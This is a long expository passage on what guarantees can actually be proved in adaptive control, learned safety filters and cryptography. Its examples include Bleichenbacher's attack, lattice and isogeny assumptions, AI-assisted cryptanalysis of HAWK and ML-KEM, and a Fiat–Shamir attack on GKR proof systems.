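Without excitation, a loop can also behave well for a long time and then burst. Suppose each output is g times the previous one, where g depends on an adjustable setting. While the output is quiet, the measurements provide little information about g, and disturbances let the setting drift. If g reaches −1, the output starts to oscillate. The oscillations provide plenty of information about g, so the controller corrects the setting, the output settles, and the drift begins again.

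Unmodelled dynamics are harder to handle than disturbances, because the controller's own actions excite them. Many of the results hold only if the plant starts close enough to its intended state. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to remove that restriction for linear plants in which sensors measure every state. Annaswamy and Fradkov mention the use of adaptive control in the JDAM guided bomb, the X-36 research aircraft and several commercial process controllers, although they say that industry has adopted it more slowly than some rival methods.

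### What a finite amount of data can guarantee

Minimizing cost is harder than achieving stability because the controller has to learn the plant, and its own feedback can prevent this. Suppose the next state is ax + bu and the controller always applies u = −x. The measurements then determine only a − b. If the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, the estimates 0.7 and 0.5 fit just as well. If u = −x is optimal for these estimates, the controller will keep using it, and no further data will correct them. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1985 proof that such false convergence can happen with positive probability.

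Random test inputs solve this problem, and learning theorists have worked out how many are needed. In 2017, Sarah Dean and colleagues studied a method for controlling a linear plant with unknown matrices. It runs N separate experiments with random inputs and fits the matrices by least squares. The error in the fit shrinks as 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. A theorem gives a bound on the error, calculated from the data, that holds with a chosen probability such as 95 percent. The designer then builds a single robust controller for every plant within that bound.

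The theorem assumes that the plant is exactly linear and does not change, that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one step to the next, and that sensors measure the whole state. Rohrs's plant violates the last assumption because its output also depends on two states that the first-order model lacks. Least squares would still give an estimate and an error bound for this plant, but the bound would be wrong.

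A controller that learns while it operates incurs extra cost from its experiments. Regret is the total extra cost over T steps compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start. Random inputs of variance s add about sT to the regret and leave a squared model error of about 1/(sT). *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* showed that the extra cost per step from model error is proportional to this squared error, which adds about 1/s over the whole run. The sum sT + 1/s is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Over a million steps, that is 2,000 units of cost, or 0.002 per step.

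Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in 2020 that this simple strategy achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better in general. They assume Gaussian noise, a fully measured state and a controller that already stabilizes the plant. Finding that first controller may be the hardest part for an aircraft that diverges within a second.

The constants in such bounds can also be enormous. Anastasios Tsiamis and colleagues proved in 2022 that for some linear plants the data needed just to find a stabilizing controller grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, if an input reaches a noisy, unstable state through a chain of ten noise-free states, each of which passes on half of what it receives, it arrives about a thousand times weaker. The data needed grow with the square of that factor, so learning which way the input pushes the last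 state takes about a million times as many measurements as it would without the chain. Plants with few inputs and long chains of states are difficult for this reason, and a designer who knows the structure can often anticipate the problem.

### Safety filters with learned models

These bounds apply to linear plants. In 2021, Annaswamy and Fradkov considered stability an open problem for a neural network controller whose plant changes unexpectedly, and they thought bursting likely. One workaround is to leave the main controller unproved and put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter passes on safe commands and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command.

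Many such filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero exactly where the system is safe. The filter requires that h never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value, so h levels off before it reaches zero. For a robot approaching a wall, h can be the distance in metres, and the rule might limit the approach speed to 3h metres per second. The robot may then move at up to 3 metres per second when it is one metre from the wall, but only 0.3 metres per second at 10 centimetres.

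This proof needs a model of how the robot moves. Suppose wind pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.6 metres per second. A filter that ignores the wind lets the robot go 20 centimetres past the limit. A filter that allows for a worst case of 1.5 metres per second stops it 30 centimetres short. A filter that uses a learned estimate of 0.5 metres per second, with an error of at most 0.2, allows for 0.7 and stops it about 3 centimetres short. The learned filter is safe as long as the error bound is correct.

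*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a bound in flight. A small neural network learns the difference between the drone's model and its actual motion, and retrains about twice a second. A second program compares the network's predictions with measurements that arrived after its training. It weights recent errors more heavily and sets the bound at the value that, say, 90 percent of the errors stay below. The filter then allows for the worst disturbance within that bound.

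The theorem assumes known limits on how quickly the disturbance and the drone's path can change. The designer has to assume the first limit because the disturbance is unknown. The 90 percent probability also applies to each moment separately, which is much weaker than a 90 percent chance of a safe flight lasting thousands of control steps. Even this figure is optimistic when conditions change, because Pan and colleagues leave out the term that the general theory of weighted prediction errors subtracts for such changes.

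The fully proved bound was also very cautious. In a simulation with a changing disturbance and one obstacle, a filter that allowed for the worst case without learning kept the robot 1.59 metres from the obstacle on average. With learning and the proved bound, the distance increased to 2.62 metres. An approximate bound, which estimates the disturbance from differences between successive measurements, reduced it to 0.36 metres. The robot avoided collision in all three cases.

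The hardware test used the approximate bound, so it is evidence for the method but not for the theorem. A 38-gram quadrotor flew figure-eights around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, with instructions to stay at least one metre from the center of each. Pan and colleagues flew five trials with each filter:

| Filter | Time inside the one-metre limit | Average distance from the limit |
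|---|---|---|
| Worst case, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Older adaptive filters | about 53% | 0.06 m |
| Learned model, four versions | 0.38% to 1.43% | 0.12 to 0.18 m |

The older adaptive filters assume that the disturbance is a known function multiplied by unknown constants, much as the proofs of 1980 did, and the wind did not fit the functions supplied. The learned filters did far better, and the worst of them went about 12 centimetres inside the limit. But the filter without a learned model was the safest in the wind. Learning helped in this test by letting the drone fly closer to the obstacles, though with slightly more violations.

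## Cryptography from 1982, its attackers and its hard problems

An attacker in cryptography may have read the design and can choose the most damaging input, unlike the wind in the drone tests, which did not depend on how the filter worked. Since 1982, cryptographers have weakened their assumptions about what the attacker can do and which mathematical problems are hard.

### The 1982 definition

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Before 1982, "secure" usually meant that an attacker could not recover the whole message. That definition is too weak to protect messages an attacker can guess. RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, originally turned the same message into the same ciphertext every time, so an attacker who expected either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both words and see which result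 matched the ciphertext.

Shafi Goldwasser, later a founder of RESI, and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter definition in 1982. In its usual form, the attacker picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them, chosen at random. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing time can guess which one correctly noticeably more than half the time. Encryption therefore has to be randomized, since otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages and see which result matches.

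Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The public key contains N, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo N, although nobody can tell this quickly without the primes. To send a 0, the sender picks a random r and sends the remainder of r² on division by N. To send a 1, the sender uses yr² in place of r². With N = 77 = 7 × 11, y = 76 and r = 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 54. The receiver, who knows the factor 7, divides by it. The remainder of 23 is 2, which is a square modulo 7 because 3² = 9 also leaves 2. The remainder of 54 is 5, which is not a square modulo 7.

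The security reduction turns any successful attacker into a method for telling squares from non-squares. Suppose a program guesses the encrypted bit correctly 51 percent of the time, whether it is 0 or 1. To classify a number x, the method multiplies x by a fresh random square, gives the product to the program, and repeats this 40,000 times. Each product is a new encryption of the same bit, so right answers should outnumber wrong ones by about 800, and the majority is wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. If telling squares from non-squares is infeasible, no such program can exist.

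The argument multiplies computing time by 40,000, so N has to be large enough that the squares problem stays infeasible even with that much more computation. The scheme is also very wasteful, because with a 2,048-bit N each message bit becomes 2,048 bits of ciphertext.

### Attackers who submit ciphertexts

This definition assumes the attacker is an eavesdropper, who has the public key and sees ciphertexts but cannot get anything decrypted. Real servers decrypt whatever people send them and often react visibly to the result. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme loses its guarantee against an attacker who can exploit this. Multiplying the ciphertext 54 by the square 4 gives 62 modulo 77, which is a different encryption of the same bit. A server that refuses to decrypt 54 but decrypts 62 therefore reveals the secret bit.

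Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed in 1998 that the danger was practical. Web servers using SSL, the protocol that then protected online shopping, received a secret key encrypted with RSA. The format required the decrypted number to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, and many servers returned an error message if it did not. An RSA ciphertext is mᵉ modulo N, where m is the message and e is public, so multiplying it by sᵉ gives a valid encryption of m·s. The attacker tries many values of s and notes which the server accepts. Each acceptance shows that m·s modulo N lies in a narrow range, which rules out most of the remaining candidates for m. About a million queries were enough to recover the message under a 1,024-bit key.

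Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon had already defined security against such attackers in 1991. Their definition lets the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted except the one under attack. The schemes that met it were too slow to use until Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a practical one in 1998. Their scheme adds two numbers to the two in an ElGamal ciphertext, as a check. A sender who follows the rules can easily compute the check, but someone who alters a ciphertext or invents one in the wrong form almost always fails it. Decryption requests therefore give the attacker only what they already knew.

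The Cramer–Shoup scheme is proven secure against a much stronger attacker than the eavesdropper in ElGamal's proof, under the same hardness assumption. The added overhead is modest, with ciphertexts twice as long as ElGamal's and about five large exponentiations per encryption instead of two.

Most software instead adopted schemes that needed less computation and whose proofs use random oracles, but the stronger definition became the usual target. Web servers kept the old RSA format longer, with added instructions to hide errors, which programmers often got wrong. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found variants of Bleichenbacher's attack that worked against 27 of the 100 highest-ranked web domains. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol, removed RSA encryption.

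### From particular hard problems to any one-way function

Early proofs each assumed that a particular problem, such as factoring, was hard. Theorists asked how little they could assume. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, any feasible program has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, and so are many functions unrelated to number theory.

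Such a function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no feasible test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose first that the function f only shuffles its inputs, so that a random x gives a random f(x). Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that if one picks a random subset of the bits of x and adds them modulo 2, nobody who sees f(x) and which bits were picked can predict the result noticeably better than a coin toss. Appending this bit to f(x) gives one more random-looking bit than went in, and repeating the step gives as many as needed.

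A general one-way function may send a million inputs to the same output and produce outputs with an obvious pattern. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby handled this by running many independent copies and mixing their outputs to spread the randomness evenly over fewer bits. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function also suffices for digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message.

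These theorems assume only that one-way functions exist, and that assumption cannot be weakened further because secure signatures and pseudorandom generators both imply it. But the constructions are far too inefficient to use. In the original generator, the seed length grows roughly as the tenth power of the function's input length, so a function with a 100-bit input needs a seed of around 10²⁰ bits. By 2012 Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng had reduced the exponent from ten to about three, which brings the seed in this example down to about a million bits, still far more than anyone would use.

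Engineers use fast designs such as AES, the standard cipher since 2001, and assume directly that they are secure. The evidence for this has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on a version of AES cut from 10 rounds to 7 between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out. Aumasson, in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), considers the model's failure to find a stronger attack perhaps more significant than the speedup.

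Public-key encryption apparently needs more than a one-way function. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that no construction that uses a one-way function only as a black box can provide it. Cryptographers therefore rely on problems whose special structure gives the holder of the private key a shortcut. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that people have found only a handful of convenient problems of this kind, and that too few researchers have studied even the older ones to rule out better attacks.

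### Problems that are hard only in the worst case

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers and solve the problem behind Cramer–Shoup. The leading replacement problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The task is to find a grid point close to the origin, given only long vectors that describe the grid.

A key generator picks a random instance of a problem, so a scheme is secure only if random instances are hard. A problem can be hard in its worst case and easy on average, but Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that for certain lattice problems, a program that solves random instances would also solve the hardest ones, up to an approximation factor.

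The proof takes an arbitrary lattice, picks lattice points at random, and blurs each with a small random shift. With enough blur, the position of each point within a coarser grid is almost perfectly random, whatever the original lattice was. Those positions form a random instance of the problem. A solution is a combination of them, with small coefficients, that cancels out. Removing the blur from this combination gives a shorter vector of the original lattice, and repeating the procedure produces shorter and shorter vectors.

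Oded Regev extended this to public-key encryption in 2005 with a problem called learning with errors. Consider two equations modulo 97 with the secret solution a = 5, b = 11:

- 3a + 14b = 72
- 20a + 7b = 80

Anyone can solve these. But changing each right-hand side by 1, to 73 and 79, changes the solution to a = 39, b = 80, which is far from the secret. An attacker can try every possibility when there are two unknowns, but no known method is feasible with 500. In Regev's scheme the public key is a long list of such noisy equations. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them, then adds half the modulus to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. The receiver, who knows the secret, can compute the total error, which is near zero for a 0 and near half the modulus for a 1.

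Regev proved that breaking the scheme would yield a quantum algorithm for approximating the hardest cases of lattice problems. In April 2024, Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors (*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, 2024). Through Regev's reduction, it would have solved approximate lattice problems for all lattices. Other researchers found an error within days, and Chen withdrew the claim. Daniel Simon announced another fast quantum algorithm in 2026. By 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that it cannot work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

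This relaxation is a clear success as a theorem, since the proof assumes only that some instances of lattice problems are hard, but it gives much less assurance about a particular key size. The reduction loses so much efficiency that, at practical sizes, even a break of the encryption would yield a lattice algorithm slower than those already known. Designers instead choose key sizes based on the computing resources that the best known attacks need. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) criticizes people who cite such a reduction as a reason to use lattice encryption without an older scheme beside it.

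### Structured lattices

Plain learning with errors also needs large keys. FrodoKEM, which uses it, has public keys of at least 9,616 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for an elliptic-curve key. ML-KEM, the encryption standard that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024, reduces this to as little as 800 bytes by using module lattices, in which each row of numbers determines a whole block of equations through a fixed algebraic rule. The worst-case theorem still applies, but only to module lattices, so the smaller keys depend on a stronger assumption.

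That assumption weakened in November 2026. An internal version of Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits the algebraic rule, and Anthropic released the result with proofs for the Lean proof checker. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the size of each block and k, the rank, is the number of blocks across.

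For a fixed k, the work such an attack requires grows much more slowly than exponentially. In a simplified case where the work is n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises it from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, whereas the work for an exponential attack that also starts at 2¹⁰⁰ would rise to 2²⁰⁰.

ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains security by raising the rank k. The new algorithm scales badly with k. CIRG estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-KEM, much more than older attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises ML-KEM users to do nothing for now. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the extra computation that a higher rank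 requires.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG expects improvements to the new attack and encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Many users already have a hybrid. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically together with an older algorithm.

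### SIDH and HAWK

Other assumptions failed outright. In supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH), which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, each side's secret was a map between two elliptic curves. SIDH was attractive because its keys were the smallest of any serious scheme designed to resist quantum computers. To make the exchange work, each side also published where its secret map sent certain points. The security proof therefore assumed that the map was hard to find even for someone who knew where those points went.

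In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that the SIDH problem was easy. They used a theorem from 1997 to turn the extra points into a test of whether a guess about part of the map was right. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE, the SIDH-based candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Larger keys would not have helped, because the attack runs in polynomial time. The reduction from breaking SIKE to the SIDH problem remained correct but was now useless. The attack does not affect the problem without the extra points, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* still lists SQIsign, a signature scheme from the same branch of mathematics.

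The same list includes HAWK, a signature scheme that hides a very regular lattice by transforming it. Its security depends on it being hard to recognize that two descriptions belong to the same lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry of HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether finding one was feasible. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found one. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing charges, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice expert.

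Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack halves the block size, which determines how much computation the main step of a lattice attack requires. The loss in overall security was smaller. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, the number of operations needed fell from an expected 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. For HAWK-512, according to Aumasson, it fell from a target of 2¹²⁸ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and speculatively to 2⁸¹.

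The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the day after the announcement. One of them, Léo Ducas, replied in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was not completely broken. Doubling the keys would restore the intended security but make the scheme too inefficient to compete. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, that a human reached similar results later the same week, and that the team had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency. Green likewise notes that the attack only combined known tools, and sees this as the kind of work AI excels at.

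HAWK shows why the numbers attached to hardness assumptions give less assurance than a measured error bound in control theory. A figure such as 128 bits measures the work required by the best known attack, so it is only an upper limit on the real security, and a new idea can lower it at any time. Two years of expert review had not changed HAWK's figure.

A scheme can also fail even though the problem it is built on remains hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to search published constructions for flaws and found eight that fail at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme. Such a scheme is supposed to lock its user into a single message, but this one could be opened to every message. Some of the failures arose because a proof or a parameter calculation used a different probability distribution from the one claimed. In each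 case the mistake was in the scheme or its analysis, not in the hardness assumption.

### The proximity-gap conjectures

A succinct proof system lets a computer prove that it did a long calculation correctly, with a proof that others can check much faster than they could redo the calculation. Blockchains use such systems, often called SNARKs. One large family encodes the record of the calculation with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats k numbers as a polynomial of degree below k and lists the polynomial's values at n points. The ratio ρ = k/n is called the rate. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than k points, so their lists differ in more than a fraction 1 − ρ of their entries.

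The verifier must check that a table is close to a valid one while reading only a few entries. If the table differs from every valid one in a fraction δ of places, each random check misses the difference with probability about 1 − δ, and q checks all miss it with probability about (1 − δ)^q. A larger δ therefore means fewer checks and a shorter proof.

To save work, the verifier tests a random mixture of tables, such as f + zg for a random number z, instead of testing f and g separately. This is safe only if, when f or g is far from every valid table, nearly all mixtures are far too. This property is called the proximity gap. Mathematicians had proved it for δ up to 1 − √ρ, the Johnson radius, but many projects assumed that it held almost up to 1 − ρ, the "capacity" of the code.

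For ρ = 1/2, the proved limit is about 0.29 and the conjectured limit is 0.5, so each check misses with probability 0.71 under the proved limit and 0.5 under the conjectured one. To reduce the chance of accepting a false table to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the verifier needs 200 checks under the proved limit and 100 under the conjectured one.

In November 2025, three papers released within about a week of each other disproved various forms of the conjecture. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, refuted three versions that well-known proof systems relied on, and proposed replacements with a slightly lower limit. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, showed that for some codes, the number of values of z that hide an error can grow as fast as any chosen power of n. They also strengthened the part that had already been proved,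 showing that the number of bad values there grows at most in proportion to n, rather than n². With a table of 2²⁰ entries and 2¹²⁸ possible values of z, this lowers the bound on the chance of a bad value from about 2⁻⁸⁸ to 2⁻¹⁰⁸, ignoring constant factors.

zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates what this means for existing systems:

| New setting | Proof size and checking time | Status |
|---|---|---|
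| Just below the refuted region | up to 2–3 percent more | still a conjecture |
| At or below the Johnson radius | about double | proved |

The time needed to produce a proof hardly changes in either case. With numbers drawn from a set of size 2¹²⁸, the new limit for ρ = 1/2 is about 0.492 instead of 0.5, which raises the number of checks from 100 to 103. The new limit may be too optimistic for systems that use smaller numbers for speed. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) found strong attacks on such systems in the range they use in practice, reported in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*.

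Designers can therefore recover a proved guarantee by accepting proofs twice as long. Proving more of the remaining range will be difficult because it would also require progress on list decoding, an old open problem about recovering messages from very noisy signals. Crites and Stewart showed this, as did Ben-Sasson and colleagues.

### P versus NP as a premise

Nearly every guarantee in this section requires at least P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. A one-way function f is easy to compute by definition, so it is easy to check whether an input x gives a known output. If P equaled NP, finding such an x would also be easy, so one-way functions could not exist. The main exception to the P ≠ NP requirement is the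 one-time pad, which uses a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved it secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

P versus NP was still open in December 2026, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, had just been disproved. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns the satisfiability problem, in which a solver must set a number of switches so that every rule on a list is met. Each rule names three switches and is met if at least one of them is in the position the rule requires. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve this problem grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI model had disproved it. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi helped check and rewrite the proof, and that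 Impagliazzo called its first version completely unreadable.

The new algorithm is still slower than any fixed power of the input length, so it does not show that P = NP. It is also useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under the cryptographer Nigel Smart's direction, applies the result to some structured lattice schemes. The resulting attack is faster in theory, but the paper finds no realistic key size at which it would beat existing methods.

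A proof that P ≠ NP would not make cryptography secure either. It would show that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, while a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random inputs. Ajtai and Regev derived average-case hardness from worst-case hardness only for lattice problems with large approximation factors. Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed in 2005 that in this range, there are short proofs both that a lattice has a very short vector and that it has none. Problems with this property are probably not among the hardest in NP, so these lattice problems could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

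## Hash functions treated as perfectly random, 1993 to 2026

The random oracle model treats a hash function as a truly random function. This is certainly an idealization, whereas a hardness assumption may turn out to be true. A truly random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs would need a table with 2²⁵⁶ entries, but a real hash function is a short program that anyone can read. Much of the cryptography in use has a security proof only in this model.

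### Why cryptographers adopted random oracles

By the early 1990s, engineers were using hash functions in ways that no theory justified. To sign a message with RSA, for example, software hashed the message and applied the private RSA operation to the result. The usual requirement for a hash function is that nobody can find two messages with the same hash, but this isn't enough to secure these signatures. RSA preserves products, so if the hash of one message equals the product of the hashes of two others, a forger can multiply the signatures on those two to get a valid signature on the first.

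Bellare and Rogaway wrote in *Random Oracles are Practical* (1993) that they knew of no formal definition that captured most of the useful properties engineers expected of a good hash function. They proposed designing each scheme for a world in which everyone, including the attacker, can query the same random function. The designer proves the scheme secure in that world and then replaces the random function with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway called this replacement "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience".

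The proof for RSA signatures shows why a random function is convenient. Suppose a forger hashes at most q messages and then forges a signature on one of them. The reduction uses this forger to undo the public RSA operation on a given number y without the private key. It runs the forger and answers its hash queries itself. For most messages, it picks a random number s, applies the public operation to s, and returns the result as the hash, which makes s the message's signature. For one message, chosen at random, it returns y. A successful forger signs that message with probability at least about 1/q, and the forged signature is then the result of undoing the public operation on y. This argument fails for a real hash function because nobody can choose its outputs.

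Random oracles also made provably secure encryption much faster. One earlier method evaluated a function like RSA separately for every bit of the message, while Bellare and Rogaway's scheme needs only one evaluation. The sender picks a random r, sends the RSA encryption of r, and masks the message with a long string of bits produced by hashing r. Attaching a hash of r concatenated with the message protects the scheme against attackers who submit their own ciphertexts for decryption.

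Bellare and Rogaway warned that a scheme must not depend on the hash function that will replace the random oracle, because it is easy to invent an artificial scheme that fails with one particular hash function. They did not formally define this "independence."

### The Fiat–Shamir transform

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had already used a hash function in place of randomness in 1986, to remove the back-and-forth from interactive proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier by answering random questions. Claus Schnorr's identification protocol is a simple example. The toy version below uses arithmetic modulo 23. The prover's secret is 7, and the published key is 2⁷ modulo 23, which is 13.

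1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends a = 2⁵, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier sends a random question, say c = 3.
3. The prover answers s = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which reduces to 4 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ equals a × 13ᶜ. Both sides leave 16.

Someone who does not know the secret can cheat if they know in advance that c will be 3. They choose an answer, say s = 6, and then calculate that a = 13 makes the two sides agree. The protocol is therefore secure only if the prover has to send a before learning c.

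The Fiat–Shamir transform sets the question c to the hash of a and all the other public information. The prover calculates c alone and publishes a and the answer s as a single message, which anyone can check by recomputing c. If a cheating prover changes a to suit c, then c changes too. If the hash also covers a document, the message is a digital signature on that document. In protocols with many rounds, each question is the hash of everything sent so far.

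David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that such signatures are secure if the hash function is a random oracle. Every new a then produces a fresh random question, so a cheat can only keep trying new values of a. In an example from *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, one question among 2²⁵⁶ is exploitable, and the chance of hitting it in 2⁵⁰ attempts is 2⁻²⁰⁶.

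Succinct proof systems in blockchains rely heavily on this transform because thousands of machines have to check each proof and cannot all question the prover.

### A scheme that fails with every hash function

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, proved that some signature and encryption schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. This holds even if the designer picks the hash function at random from a large family and publishes the choice.

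The construction takes a secure signature scheme and adds a harmful rule. In simplified form, the signer treats each message as a computer program, runs it with the message itself as input, and compares the output with the message's hash. If they match, the signer reveals the private key, and otherwise it signs as usual.

The rule is harmless with a random oracle, because the program cannot query the oracle and its 256-bit output matches the hash with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the scheme uses SHA-256 instead, the attacker submits the code of SHA-256 as the message. Running that code on the message gives the message's hash, so the signer reveals the key. The same attack works for any other hash function, because each one has code. The scheme names no particular hash function, so it formally complies with Bellare and Rogaway's warning.

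A signer who must finish within a fixed time limit cannot run every program that might be a hash function. Canetti and his coauthors solved this problem with a type of short proof that Silvio Micali had constructed. The attacker attaches a proof of what the program would output, and the signer only has to check it.

They also identified the property that real hash functions lack. A relation between inputs and outputs is evasive if nobody can feasibly find an input that satisfies it when a random oracle supplies the output. A hash function is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation, nobody can feasibly find such an input for the real function either. No family of hash functions has this property if its functions accept their own descriptions as input. The relation "y is the output of the function described by x on input x" is evasive, but anyone can satisfy it by giving the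 hash function its own description.

Therefore, no general theorem can justify replacing the random oracle with a real function. Researchers can still remove the oracle from particular schemes or restrict the relations that the hash function has to resist.

Most cryptographers kept using random oracles. Canetti and his coauthors called their schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the flaw. In the early 2000s, other researchers constructed interactive protocols that become insecure under the Fiat–Shamir transform with any hash function, but they too had designed the protocols to fail. "Nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way", Canetti said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), but he called the continued use of the transform "a leap of faith".

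This defence works when the designers of a protocol write every part of it. In a general-purpose proof system, users supply the program whose result they want to prove, and a malicious user can put the harmful rule in that program.

### An attack on a proof system in use

In 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, planned a prize for breaking a Fiat–Shamir proof made with the hash function Poseidon, and asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review the announcement. According to Quanta Magazine, Rothblum found the wording too loose because protocols that fail with every hash function had been known for decades, and he was startled that the foundation's cryptographers did not know about them. Rothblum and two of those cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, then looked for a practical protocol with the same weakness.

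They chose a proof system based on the GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Rothblum's brother Guy had designed. The system proves statements about arithmetic circuits, which are programs written as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a prime or in a similar number system. The prover claims that a public circuit produces a certain output, possibly on a secret input. Before answering questions, the prover sends a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the secret input.

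If the output is a pair of numbers, the verifier draws the straight line through the first number at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. A wrong pair gives a different line, which meets the correct one in at most one point. The verifier therefore picks a random X and asks for the height there. If there are about 2¹²⁸ possible values of X, a false claim survives this step with probability at most about 2⁻¹²⁸. The protocol then reduces the claim about this height to a claim about the layer below, and repeats this down to the input.

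Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, built a circuit whose real and claimed lines meet exactly where the verifier looks. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, X is the hash of the circuit's fingerprint, the claimed output and the commitment. The malicious circuit calculates this hash, γ, and outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1). The prover claims that the output is (0, 0), which is impossible because γ and γ − 1 always differ. With arithmetic modulo 97 and γ = 31, the heights are:

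| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real output | 31 | 30 | 0 |

The verifier checks only X = 31, where both lines have height 0. The claim about that point is true, so the prover can answer all the remaining questions honestly.

The circuit needs its own fingerprint to calculate γ, but it cannot contain that fingerprint, because adding it would change the circuit and therefore the fingerprint. The prover instead supplies the fingerprint as the secret input. The circuit calculates the commitment to this input and hashes everything exactly as the verifier will.

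The attack requires a circuit with enough depth, which is the number of operations that must follow one another. If the hash function has depth d_h and the commitment has depth d_c, the circuit needs depth d_h + d_c plus a small constant. By the first main theorem, whatever hash function is used, once the proof system accepts circuits of this depth, there is an explicit circuit for which a cheating prover can produce a convincing proof of a false statement.

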